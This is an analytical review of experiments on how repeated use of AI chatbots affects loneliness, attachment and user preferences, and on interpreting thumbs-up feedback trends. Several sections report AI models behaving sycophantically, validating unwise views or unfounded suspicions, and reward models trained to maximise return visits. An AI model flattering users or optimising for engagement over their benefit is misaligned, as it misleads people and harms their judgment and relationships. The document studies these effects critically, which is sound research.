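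This is good evidence against a large average effect of three weeks with Replika, but it can't rule out a small one. With fewer than 80 people per group, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations. The loneliness effects in the earlier OpenAI and MIT trial were about 0.05 standard deviations. Detecting effects that small would take around 6,000 people per group, or perhaps 1,500 if starting scores explained three quarters of the variation, so the Replika trial doesn't contradict the earlier one. It also compared Replika with a pleasant pastime, so if both activities made people a little less lonely, the comparison would show no difference.

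Guingrich and Graziano put more emphasis on differences within the Replika group. People who saw Replika as more human also thought it had affected their relationships more. But people were not randomly assigned to see Replika as more or less human, and those who saw it as more human scored no differently on the social health scale. They may simply give higher ratings to anything that seems lively to them. People who played word games showed the same tendency, but more weakly.

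Four weeks after the trial ended, 62% of respondents in the word-game group said they had kept playing, while 22% of those in the Replika group said they had kept using the app. This is evidence against the idea that a few weeks of companion chat is enough to hook most people. But the participants had not sought out a companion, and people who do may respond differently.

### Attachment without clear dependence

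Chandra and colleagues studied personal conversations with AI, the kind of use that most worries people. For five weeks in the summer of 2024, 89 people talked to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for ten minutes a day about topics such as their relationships, stress or health. Another 60 used AI and the internet as they normally would. These counts exclude the participants who dropped out, about a quarter of the total. The researchers balanced the groups by gender, mental health and previous AI use, and deliberately recruited lonely people.

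Feelings of attachment to AI rose by 61% in the emotional-use group and by 28% in the other group, a difference of 33 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2 to 64 points, so the real difference could be tiny or very large. Perceived empathy rose by 26 points more in the emotional-use group, and the statistical support for that difference was much stronger. Dependence scores hardly differed, but the interval runs from −12 to +10 points, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible.

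Percentages make the attachment result sound larger than it is. On a five-point scale, a one-point rise is a 100% increase from 1 but only a 25% increase from 4. On average, participants still disagreed that they felt attached, though 36 of the 89 in the emotional-use group agreed by the end. The study also tested 20 outcomes in this way without correcting for the number of tests, and the attachment result is weak enough that it might not remain statistically significant after a correction.

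The groups also answered slightly different questions. People in the emotional-use group rated the assistant the researchers gave them, while the others rated AI in general. People grow attached more easily to a particular chatbot that remembers earlier conversations than to AI in general, so some of the difference between the groups' ratings may come from the wording.

People in the emotional-use group said they had become more comfortable talking to AI about personal problems, stress, social situations and health, though not about wanting companionship. This is the most relevant finding on whether use changes later requests, because some of them seem likely to raise these subjects more often. The study didn't check whether they did so after it ended, when nobody was asking them to.

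### Giving up AI for two weeks

Zhao and colleagues instead tested what happens when people stop using assistants. In mid-2026, they recruited 625 people in the United States who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They randomly assigned 306 to avoid AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to avoid them for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of common assistants and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

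People who gave up AI for two weeks became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the others. If loneliness scores vary as much as they did in the OpenAI and MIT trial, this would be about 0.08 points on that trial's four-point scale. They also reported seeing more people in person and feeling more supported, but their emotional state and general well-being didn't change significantly. In written answers, about 8% described asking friends, family or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. This could plausibly explain the result, though 42% said their social lives had changed little or not at all.

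Unequal dropout is a concern here too. In the two-week group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% in the one-day group, perhaps because abstaining for two weeks earned an $80 bonus and abstaining for one day earned less than $6. For dropout alone to explain the loneliness result, the additional people missing from the one-day group would need to have improved by about 0.7 standard deviations more than those who stayed, which is hard to believe. Dropout could account for part of the effect, although the researchers got similar estimates after weighting for it.

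Self-reports are a bigger worry, because everyone knew whether they had given up AI, and people who had done so for two weeks may have expected to feel more sociable. Two weeks after the trial, the two-week group still reported being less lonely than the other group, by 0.16 standard deviations, and said they were using AI less. Yet among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups' changes in use did not differ significantly. The records are noisy and may have missed a real difference, but they suggest that people's reports changed more than their behaviour did.

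Loneliness fell more among people who had had their accounts for longer, but the fall was unrelated to how many minutes a day they used ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes more embedded in people's routines over time. But early adopters differ from later ones in many other ways, and those differences could also explain the result, because the trial could not assign when people signed up.

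### The shrinking supply of non-users

Trials that give an assistant to people who have never used one are getting harder to run because fewer such people remain. Zhao and colleagues argue that this may make trials like theirs increasingly necessary. The remaining non-users are also becoming less typical. If most of them avoid AI out of distrust or lack of interest, their response to it is weak evidence of how it affected the people who took it up eagerly.

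Taking the assistant away brings a different selection problem, because the trial could enroll only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Someone who needs ChatGPT for their job, or who confides in it every night, might well refuse. The people who rely on AI most are therefore the least likely to take part, and the average effect among participants could badly misstate what AI does to these heavy users. Offering randomly chosen people a much higher payment would help researchers see whether those who agree only at the higher payment respond differently.

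Recruits may also break the rules. Among those who completed the final survey, 81% of the two-week group fully abstained, compared with 92% of the one-day group. If people who lapsed got no benefit, the effect of abstaining would be about 0.12 standard deviations instead of 0.10. The extension covered only one browser, and the researchers had to rely on people to report their own lapses when they used assistants other than ChatGPT on their phones.

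Even if every participant stopped using the assistant as instructed, removing it would not simply reverse the effects of adopting it. If two years with an assistant had led someone to let several friendships lapse, two weeks without it would not restore them, and the trial would underestimate the harm. Removal can also have effects that never having the tool would not, such as irritation at losing something a person has built their working day around.

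Researchers studying how an assistant's behaviour affects people can avoid much of this by comparing versions of the assistant, as Fang and colleagues did. Nobody has to go without AI, so even people who depend on it can take part. But such a trial cannot measure the total effect of having an assistant.

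## Testing whether repeated use changes what users like and choose

Trials of loneliness and dependence measure how assistants affect people's lives. Developers who train on feedback also need to know whether people still like the same replies after a month of use, and whether they come back because they like them. Several trials from 2025 and 2026 measured liking and continued use separately, and the two did not always change together.

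### Three judgments that feedback can mix up

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure something gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it out again. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes they no longer enjoy. Judging a reply helpful is different from both, since a person can find advice about a tax form helpful without enjoying it or wanting more.

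| Judgment | How researchers measure it | Closest signal a company collects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Ratings of how engaging or likeable a conversation was | Hearts and many thumbs-up |
| Wanting to return | Sadness when conversations end, plans to seek more | Whether the user comes back |
| Finding it helpful | Ratings of how helpful a conversation was | Thumbs on practical tasks, comparisons by paid annotators |

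A model trained on one of these signals may do worse on another. Han and colleagues chose hearts as the reward for Meta's chatbot partly because people who gave more of them tended to stay. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. This is a weak link, equivalent to a chance of about 52% instead of 50%. When the team put more weight on hearts in training, the model's helpfulness score fell. The team acknowledges that the heart predictor mainly captures a positive tone.

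Companies can also train for return visits more directly. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) tested this on Chai, a chat platform. One reward model predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether the user would accept the last message without asking for a new one, and a third whether both would happen. After 30 days, retention was about 30% higher with the third model than with no reward model. This shows that such training brings people back, but not that they benefited from the conversations.

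People can even rate one option higher and choose the other. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports this pattern across four studies. A company could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether people prefer comfort from AI or from humans, depending on whether it looked only at ratings or only at choices.

### A month with warmer and colder models

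The most detailed evidence on how these judgments change comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, gave people versions of one model that differed in how strongly their behavior encouraged a relationship with the user.

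They did this with a steering vector. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. The team trained one more list, the vector, on about 16,000 pairs of replies, in which one reply sought a relationship and the other kept its distance. During a conversation, they added a multiple of this vector to the activations at one layer:

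$$a' = a + \lambda v$$

Here $a$ is the original activation, $v$ is the steering vector and $\lambda$ sets the strength. A positive $\lambda$ makes relationship-seeking replies more likely, meaning replies with jokes, expressions of emotion, claims of lived experience and interest in the user. A negative $\lambda$ makes replies cold and formal. The trial used five values of $\lambda$, from −1 to +1 in steps of 0.5, on Meta's Llama-3.1-70B.

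Written instructions could also make a model warmer, but users can override them by asking for a different manner. In simulated conversations where the user did this, models following written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25 points.

The vector changed sycophancy as well as warmth. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at $\lambda=-1.5$ to 88.6% at $\lambda=+1.5$, though the trial used a somewhat narrower range of $\lambda$. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of a friendly manner from the effect of being agreed with.

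The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race. They talked to their assigned model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned whether each person discussed emotional matters or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% reached the final session, with no significant difference between versions. Dropout is therefore a much smaller concern than in the OpenAI and MIT trial, which lost three fifths of its participants.

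A separate group of 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. Both groups came from the same pool, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to have one conversation or 20.

### Less liking and more attachment

The table compares the warm versions (positive $\lambda$) with the cold ones (negative $\lambda$). All measures run from 0 to 100.

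| Measure | Warm minus cold, on average | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | Advantage fell from 11 points to 4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 | No significant change |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 | Fell with all versions, faster with warm ones |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose with all versions, faster with warm ones |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured only before and after |

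Kirk and colleagues describe the warm versions' falling advantage in engagement as habituation, the weakening of a response with repeated exposure. But habituation to warmth accounts for only about half of the fall. As people tired a little of warmth, their ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session, or about 3.2 points over the month. Ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 points a session, or about 3.6 points, as people got used to coldness. The average across both groups would have barely moved, so a company that tracked only its overall rating could have missed both changes.

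The result matters for training because developers often collect preferences from single conversations. In this trial, warmth raised engagement by 11 points in the first conversation, nearly three times its effect by session 20. The version at +0.5 was the most engaging, rather than the warmest version, which people liked less.

Helpfulness ratings depended on the subject but hardly on warmth. People rated emotional conversations 4.3 points less helpful than political ones on average, and the gap widened by 0.28 points a session. Judgments of helpfulness can therefore change over time too, at least when people bring the same kind of personal problem to a chatbot every day.

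The rise in sadness, which the researchers call separation distress, needs more cautious interpretation. It came mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose access to the model, so a question about conversations being over meant something different than it had in week one, when more conversations were coming. The 6-point average difference between the warm and cold versions is solid, because everyone answered the same question on the same dates. The evidence that this difference grew is weaker, because the increase was about 3 points between the first and last weeks and barely reached statistical significance.

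The researchers also tested attachment through behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the AI and finishing immediately. Payment was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time and earned no extra money. Of those who had talked to the AI for a month, 44% said goodbye, compared with roughly 28% after a single conversation, which means the odds were about twice as high. Warm versions did not get significantly more goodbyes than cold ones overall, partly because people with the coldest version also said goodbye fairly often. Saying goodbye left 16% of those people feeling more negative about the AI, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

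The result most relevant to drift is about future companionship. After adjustment for their answers before the trial, people who had used a warm version rated their likelihood of seeking companionship from AI 5.8 points higher (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 8.5). Emotional conversations raised this rating by 7.5 points compared with political ones. A single conversation with a warm version had no significant effect a month later, which Kirk and colleagues take as a sign that repeated exposure matters. But people who had 20 conversations answered right after the last one, while those who had one answered after a month without any, so the effect of 20 conversations might also fade in a month.

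Wanting to use the AI more was not accompanied by better emotional or social health. The team combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, well-being and social connection into one score for emotional health and one for social health. Compared with cold versions of the AI, warm versions changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.05) and social health by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but small average effects of warmth over a month. They don't rule out effects of AI use itself, because everyone in the comparison used AI.

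People assigned to emotional conversations ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The emotional group was no worse off than people who had only one conversation, while the politics group seemed better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations took up time that people could have spent on something more beneficial. This is plausible, but it relies on the comparison with the one-conversation group, which the researchers did not randomize. The reported benefit of political conversations, 0.09, is also far from the middle of its published interval (0.08 to 0.25), so one of these numbers may be wrong.

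### Do liking and wanting separate in the same person?

Average liking can fall while average sadness about stopping rises, even if no individual changes in both ways, because some people may like the AI less while others grow attached. To check, Kirk and colleagues estimated how each participant's liking and sadness about stopping changed over time. Both rose for 45% of participants and both fell for 18%. For 14%, liking rose and sadness fell. The remaining 23% liked the AI less over time but were sadder to stop, which the researchers interpret as a signal of developing dependence.

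The 23% of participants who liked the AI less over time but grew sadder to stop is a smaller share than we would expect if the two changes were unrelated. Overall, 41% liked the AI less and 68% grew sadder to stop, so about 28% would show both by chance. This suggests that liking and wanting tended to move together. The groups also depend only on whether each trend was above or below zero, so someone whose liking barely fell is in the same group as someone whose liking fell sharply.

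The comparison between versions is better evidence. About one more person in every 23 fell into this group with warm versions than with cold ones. The difference was one in every 11 between people who discussed emotional topics with a warm version and people who discussed political topics with a cold one. A minority of users may therefore become more attached to an assistant while enjoying it less, and a warm manner makes this somewhat more common.

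### Choosing AI for personal matters

Kirk and colleagues asked people how likely they were to seek AI companionship, but not whether they would choose it over a person. Yaoxi Shi and colleagues asked that second question in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, published in August 2026. Their paper and the OpenAI and MIT paper on loneliness and dependence report different outcomes from the same 28-day experiment with 981 people. The two papers are therefore not independent evidence, and the problems with dropout apply to both.

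On the first and last days, participants chose whom they would talk to about personal issues. They could tick more than one option: a chatbot, a person online, a person face to face, or no preference. The share choosing a chatbot rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share choosing a person fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Some participants chose both.

| Assigned conversations | Chose AI at the start | Chose AI after 28 days | Change in points |
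|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | +11.6 |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | +9.5 |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | −1.2 |

The differences between these groups are more informative than the overall rise, because an outside event would probably also have affected the people who discussed non-personal topics. The content of the conversations therefore seems to matter.

However, the groups already differed at the start, when 31.6% of the personal group chose AI and only 20.2% of the non-personal group did. With about 327 people in each group, random assignment would produce a starting difference this large less than once in 200 trials. The difference probably arose because the analysis includes only people who finished. Those who disliked discussing personal matters with a chatbot may have quit the personal group, leaving people who were easier to persuade. Shi and colleagues adjusted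 for each person's starting choice, but this can't correct for a difference between the groups in how readily people change their minds.

The comparison between the open-ended and non-personal groups is more trustworthy because the groups started closer together. Their changes still differed by 10.7 points. The comparison is also closer to ordinary use, because people in the open-ended group chose their own topics and only about a tenth of their conversations were for emotional support.

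Shi and colleagues also found that people whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to choose AI at the end. But the researchers did not randomly assign the amount of validation. Users who were already inclined to confide in a chatbot would have shared more feelings for it to validate, which could explain the link.

Two experiments in the same paper tested the effect of a single conversation. People recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then assigned them to one or the other, regardless of their preference, for a five-minute text chat. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI chose to discuss their next emotional experience with an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

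The choices people made beforehand suggest that the gap of nearly 25 points does not reflect a strong pull towards AI. The percentages in the middle column are calculated from the paper's counts for each group.

| Assigned partner | Chose AI before the chat | Chose AI after the chat |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 68% | 70.1% |
| Human stranger | 62% | 45.5% |

Preferences hardly changed overall in the group that talked to an AI. Most of the gap comes from people who talked to a stranger and then became more willing to choose one. The later question offered "a human stranger" instead of "another participant", so the two columns are not perfectly comparable. Still, the experiments support the broader conclusion that people become more open to whichever kind of partner they have just tried, whether AI or human. Every group had a conversation, so the experiments cannot show how much an AI chat changes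 preferences by itself.

In the same experiments, people rated the AI conversation more favourably if they had wanted an AI partner, although an automated check found the AI's replies equally empathic whether or not they had wanted one. A product whose users have all chosen it will therefore tend to get higher ratings for its replies than a random sample of people would give them.

### Sycophantic AI and satisfaction with other people

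Growing fonder of an assistant might also change how people see the alternatives. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues examined this in five studies, published in May 2026 as *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They compared a sycophantic AI, which supported the user's views, with a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking sides. Two of the studies also included a challenging AI that questioned the user's views. Only one study lasted longer than a single sitting.

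| Participants | Contact with AI | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 228 | None | People wanted emotional support and validation more from someone close than from AI |
| 391 | One conversation | Sycophantic AI provided more of both than neutral AI, but no more practical information |
| 592 | One conversation | After sycophantic AI, people expected to need more effort to be understood by someone close |
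| 1,364 | 12 conversations over three weeks, or none | People with sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their social interactions than those with neutral AI |
| 500 | Three short conversations in one sitting | 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic AI over a neutral or challenging one |

In the three-week trial, social satisfaction averaged 5.51 on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic AI and 5.70 with the neutral one. The difference is small, about the same as one person in five answering one step lower. The groups did not differ significantly in how much time they spent with others. Users of the sycophantic AI therefore seem to have judged their social lives slightly more harshly without spending less time with others.

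It is unclear whether the sycophantic AI lowered social satisfaction or the neutral one raised it, perhaps by helping people see a friend's side of a dispute. A fourth group used no study AI, but it can't serve as a baseline because the researchers asked about social satisfaction during the trial, and this group answered only the first and last surveys. The topics also made a large effect more likely, because the researchers chose situations in which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

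People who used the sycophantic AI were also more inclined to take personal problems to it. They still preferred friends and family, but by 0.37 points less than people who used the neutral AI. This difference appeared early and then persisted, so it looks more like a quick response to the AI's style than a preference that kept growing with use.

Users' feeling of being understood by the AI did grow over the three weeks with both the sycophantic and the neutral AI, and faster with the sycophantic one, although neither remembered earlier conversations. In Kirk's trial, this feeling declined. The results may differ because Ibrahim and colleagues gave all their versions the same instructions on tone and varied only how they responded to the user's views. People may tire of jokes and displays of emotion but not of agreement. The trials also differed in their topics and questions, so this is only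 a guess, but it is worth testing because developers can adjust tone and agreement separately.

In the final study, a majority chose the sycophantic AI after three exchanges with each version. This is evidence of a static bias, but the study did not test whether weeks of flattery would make that choice more common.

### Tiring of warmth and growing attached

Approval often rises in shorter trials. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked with an AI about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They came to feel closer to the AI and to rate it as more competent and useful, whether or not the researchers had personalized it.

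This is compatible with Kirk's finding that people felt less understood over time. Kirk and colleagues first measured attachment at the end of week one, after five conversations, the point at which the five-day trial ended. Closeness could rise during the first few days and fall later, which would explain both results.

Novelty can also push early ratings up, if a new chatbot seems exciting, or down, if people need a few sessions to learn what to ask it. Kirk's comparison of warm and cold versions removes the effect of any novelty they shared, but a chatbot that jokes and confides may seem more novel than one that doesn't. If the engagement gap had kept closing at the same rate, it would have disappeared about 12 sessions after the trial ended, but it could just as well have levelled off at 4 points.

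Different measures can give conflicting results even within one short study. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) followed users of a companion agent for 14 days. They used it about as often at the end as at the beginning and rated it slightly more helpful in the second week (5.14) than in the first (4.94). But their opening messages shrank by 3.4% a day, or about 36% over the two weeks. They may have been losing interest, or they may have just learned that the agent needed less explanation.

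A user can therefore tire of an assistant's manner while growing attached to the assistant, and the two changes together could affect feedback in a way that neither would alone. Suppose someone has 10 conversations a week with a warm assistant and gives a thumbs-up in 10% of them. Two months later they enjoy each conversation less and give a thumbs-up in only 8%, but they have grown attached and have 15 conversations a week. Their approval rate has fallen by a fifth, but their weekly thumbs-up have risen from 1.0 to 1.2. A developer who looks at the rate would conclude that the user likes the assistant less, while one who trains on every thumbs-up would collect more approval of warmth than before.

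This argument depends on attached users coming back more often, which Kirk's study could not test because it scheduled the same number of conversations for everyone. It also remains unclear how far people's tastes changed, because participants kept rating the version they had been using. Someone bored with one model's jokes might still enjoy another's. None of these trials ended by asking both groups to judge the same unfamiliar replies, which would be needed to separate a change in taste from boredom with one model.

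### Stated choices, paid participants and older models

Most of these results concern what people say they would do, and their answers depend heavily on the question. In the short experiments by Shi and colleagues, most people chose AI when the alternative was a stranger. In the 28-day study, where "human" could mean a friend, only a quarter chose AI at the start. If more people say they would choose AI, that suggests they are more open to it, but it doesn't show that anyone called a friend less often.

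Akbulut and colleagues' trial has a similar limit, because all three groups used AI. After five days, people in two of the groups said they were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. People in the third group, whose AI had access to their answers to a survey about their lives, were about as comfortable asking friends and experts as before. Five days of thinking about difficult relationships, rather than the AI, could have made people warier of asking for advice. In the same trial, the number of personal details in messages rose faster among people whose AI remembered earlier conversations, though they did not report disclosing more than the others.

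Records of voluntary use are the best check on the questionnaires, and the little evidence available about such use suggests weaker attachment than the questionnaires do. In the trial that compared Replika with word games, few of the people given Replika said they had kept using it afterwards, though this is also self-reported.

Payment probably affects the results too. Kirk's participants earned £12 an hour plus bonuses for completing weeks, which kept people in the trial who might have abandoned a boring chatbot at home. This helps in measuring habituation, because bored participants stay and give low ratings. In a commercial product they would leave, and the average rating among the remaining users could stay level or even rise. Payment could also make participants sadder at the end, since they were losing income as well as a chatbot. That would apply equally to all versions of the model,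 so it can't easily explain why warm versions produced more sadness than cold ones.

Only one of these projects followed people for as long as a year. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) resurveyed 114 participants from Chandra and colleagues' five-week study of emotional use. Those with stronger practical, social, entertainment or escape motives for using AI in 2024 reported more problematic use in 2025. Using AI to manage feelings explained most of this link, and how often people used it explained much less.

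This fits the idea that attachment depends more on what people use AI for than on how much they use it. But the survey measured emotional use and problematic use at the same time, so either could have led to the other. The two also overlap by definition, because the questionnaire on problematic use counts turning to AI to relieve anxiety as a symptom. Suh and colleagues measured problematic use only once, so they can't show that it increased.

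All the longer trials with named models used old ones. Kirk's trial used Llama-3.1-70B, the 28-day study used GPT-4o, and the three-week sycophancy trial, run in 2026, used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. Newer models could hold people's interest longer if their conversation is more varied, or annoy people less if they flatter less. Shi's five-minute experiments gave similar results with GPT-4o and the much newer Claude Opus 4.6, so the immediate effect on choices doesn't seem to depend on one old model. No comparable check exists for changes that take weeks.

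## Reading thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings over time

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of rated conversations from Anthropic, reports that the thumbs-up share of users' ratings of Claude rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.6% by November 2025. These ratings come only from people who chose to give them, whereas participants in the trials of warm and cold models had to rate every conversation. The share may have risen because Claude improved, because its users became easier to please, or because different people started rating.

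### What can move the share of thumbs-up

In the first section's example, 80% of replies satisfy users, who rate 1% of the replies that satisfy them and 4% of those that don't. If dissatisfied users rate half as often, the thumbs-up share rises from 50% to 67%. Two other changes have the same effect, as these counts for 100,000 replies show.

| What changed | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Thumbs-up share |
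|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 800 | 800 | 50% |
| Dissatisfied users rate half as often | 800 | 400 | 67% |
| Satisfied users rate twice as often | 1,600 | 800 | 67% |
| Satisfying replies rise from 80% to 89% | 889 | 444 | 67% |

The total number of ratings rises by half in the third row, which helps identify that row. The total is little help in telling the second row (1,200 ratings) from the fourth (1,333), even though users are happier in only one of them.

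If $q$ is the share of replies that satisfy, and $c_+$ and $c_-$ are the chances that a satisfied and a dissatisfied user will rate, then

$$\frac{\text{thumbs-up}}{\text{thumbs-down}}=\frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{c_+}{c_-}$$

For Claude, this ratio rose 64%, from 3.1 to 5.1. If 80% of replies were satisfying at the start and rating habits stayed the same, satisfaction must have risen to 87%. If satisfaction stayed the same instead, dissatisfied users must have become 39% less likely to rate, relative to satisfied ones. Either change is believable over a year.

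An analyst therefore has to check who is rating. The coding-assistant study *Reading Between the Lines* collected about 200 ratings from 372 users, so at least 170 gave none, and a few keen raters could move the average by joining or leaving. Morandi and Viswanathan note that raters tend to be either very satisfied or very dissatisfied, and that a simple average of their ratings can be 40 to 50 percentage points away from the true quality. A constant error would barely affect a trend, but this one changes whenever the mix of raters does. The best check is to compare people who rated in both periods, but Anthropic separates ratings from user IDs, which makes this difficult.

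The conversations that users rate may also change. Comparing their topics and lengths with those of a random sample of all conversations from the same month would show whether users had started to choose different kinds of conversations to rate.

The design of the rating button also affects the ratings. Suppose the company in the example replaces a small icon with a question after each reply, and 10% of both satisfied and dissatisfied users answer it. This change immediately raises the thumbs-up share from 50% to 80%. Analysts need the dates of such redesigns, and ideally a test that shows the old and new designs to random groups of users. Sharma and colleagues do not discuss interface changes as a possible cause of their trends.

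Finally, the models change too, so analysts should compare early and late ratings of the same model. However, the people who still use a model after its successor comes out may be unusual. Someone who dislikes change, for example, might stay with the old model and rate it more highly than the people who left would have.

### Anthropic's study of rated conversations

Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Because a transcript seldom reveals what someone really values, the researchers measured **disempowerment potential**, a conversation's potential to lead to one of these outcomes. For example, Claude might confirm a user's unfounded suspicion that a neighbour is spying on them, declare the user's partner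 a narcissist, or write every message in a breakup for the user to send unchanged.

One Claude model screened out conversations with no relevant content, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each type of harm. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, 0.076% had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one type of harm, compared with fewer than 1% of those on software development.

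Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so the team used thumbs data to look further back. They sampled 563,612 rated interactions from October 2024 to November 2025, about 43,000 for each full month. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, most sharply from around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The six topics with the highest rates, which include mental health and personal relationships, became more common. The share also rose within those topics, so the change in topics can't fully explain the increase. But the categories are broad, so the questions people ask within a topic could also have changed. For example, asking Claude what to buy a partner for their birthday and asking whether to leave that partner both count as relationships.

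The same classifier labelled the whole period, so a change of method can't explain the trend. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but that standard is lenient here because the trend depends on the boundary between mild and moderate, which are only one level apart. If newer Claude models phrase the same advice more emphatically, the classifier could move many borderline conversations from mild to moderate.

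Interactions flagged for each of the three types of potential harm got thumbs-up more often than the overall average of 79.8%. Approval was also above average when the user showed signs of having adopted a false belief. It was well below average when the user showed signs of having acted against their own values, often by expressing regret. People can therefore approve of a harmful conversation if they haven't noticed the harm.

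Timing may account for part of the higher approval of flagged interactions. They were more common in later months, when Claude's thumbs-up rate was higher overall. From July 2025 the monthly average was between 81% and 84%, so comparing flagged interactions with others from the same month could shrink the gap by up to about 4 points. The higher approval did hold across all topics.

The researchers also found that the riskiest topics tended to be most popular in the months when their flagged share was highest, with a correlation of 0.92 for mental health. This adds little, because any two series that rise steadily over 14 months will be strongly correlated, even if they are unrelated.

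### Why the flagged share rose

Sharma and colleagues consider several explanations and think more than one probably applies. They doubt that users' lives simply became harder, since there is no obvious reason for vulnerability in the whole population to rise steadily for a year. The table lists the other main possibilities and the evidence that would support each.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
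|---|---|
| Different people began giving feedback | The flagged share rises among rated conversations but not in random samples of all conversations |
| Better models left fewer basic failures to complain about | Complaints about failed tasks fall, while flagged ratings per million conversations stay level |
| Users became more comfortable confiding in Claude | The same people disclose more as they gain experience, while newcomers using the same model do not |
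| New Claude models behaved differently | When old and new models answer the same stored messages, the classifier flags the new replies more often |

The published numbers limit how much the second explanation can account for. Suppose the thumbs-up share rose only because complaints about failed tasks disappeared, and none of those complaints had been flagged. About 9 of every 100 ratings in October 2024 would have to disappear. The share of every other kind of rating would then grow by about a tenth, so a flagged share of 3.0% would become 3.3%. The thumbs-up share also rose mostly before May 2025, while the flagged share rose fastest afterwards. Disappearing complaints are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the sharp summer increase in the flagged share.

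That increase began around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. It continued for several months, whereas a change in the models' behaviour alone should have produced a jump as people switched to them. Growing comfort with Claude could explain a gradual rise, but so could a slow change in who gives feedback. Anthropic could help separate these two explanations by repeating its December 2025 random sample of all conversations each year. If the flagged share stayed level in those samples but kept rising in the thumbs data, a change in who gives feedback would be the likely cause.

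### How much a static bias explains

A constant preference for agreement could explain why flagged interactions get more approval, and short experiments provide good evidence for one. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or condemned their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that did one or the other. Participants rated the endorsing replies 9–15% higher in quality. In the live chats, the difference was 0.46 points on a seven-point scale. People who got the endorsing model also said they were more likely to use it again, and they became surer that they had been right and less willing to apologize.

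These preferences appeared after a single interaction, so drift isn't needed to explain them. But the experiments had no neutral version, because people often took neutral replies as approval. The experiments measure the gap between being supported and being told off, which is a bigger difference than users would notice if an assistant became slightly more agreeable.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared an ordinary assistant with versions of the same model instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the objective version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. Two hundred people then discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, they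 rated the objective version 0.78 points less respectful and 0.64 points less satisfying than the ordinary one. In a separate study, 198 people used the four versions for feedback on emails they had written, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions.

The policy questions had no correct answer and the researchers measured accuracy separately, so nobody in these studies chose a wrong answer over a right one. The objective version may also have disagreed in an irritating way, although it was instructed to be respectful. Neither sycophantic version got significantly better ratings than the ordinary assistant, which is more useful for interpreting a trend. With about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a difference of a quarter of a point. Still, the result suggests that adding flattery to an already agreeable assistant may not increase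 approval much.

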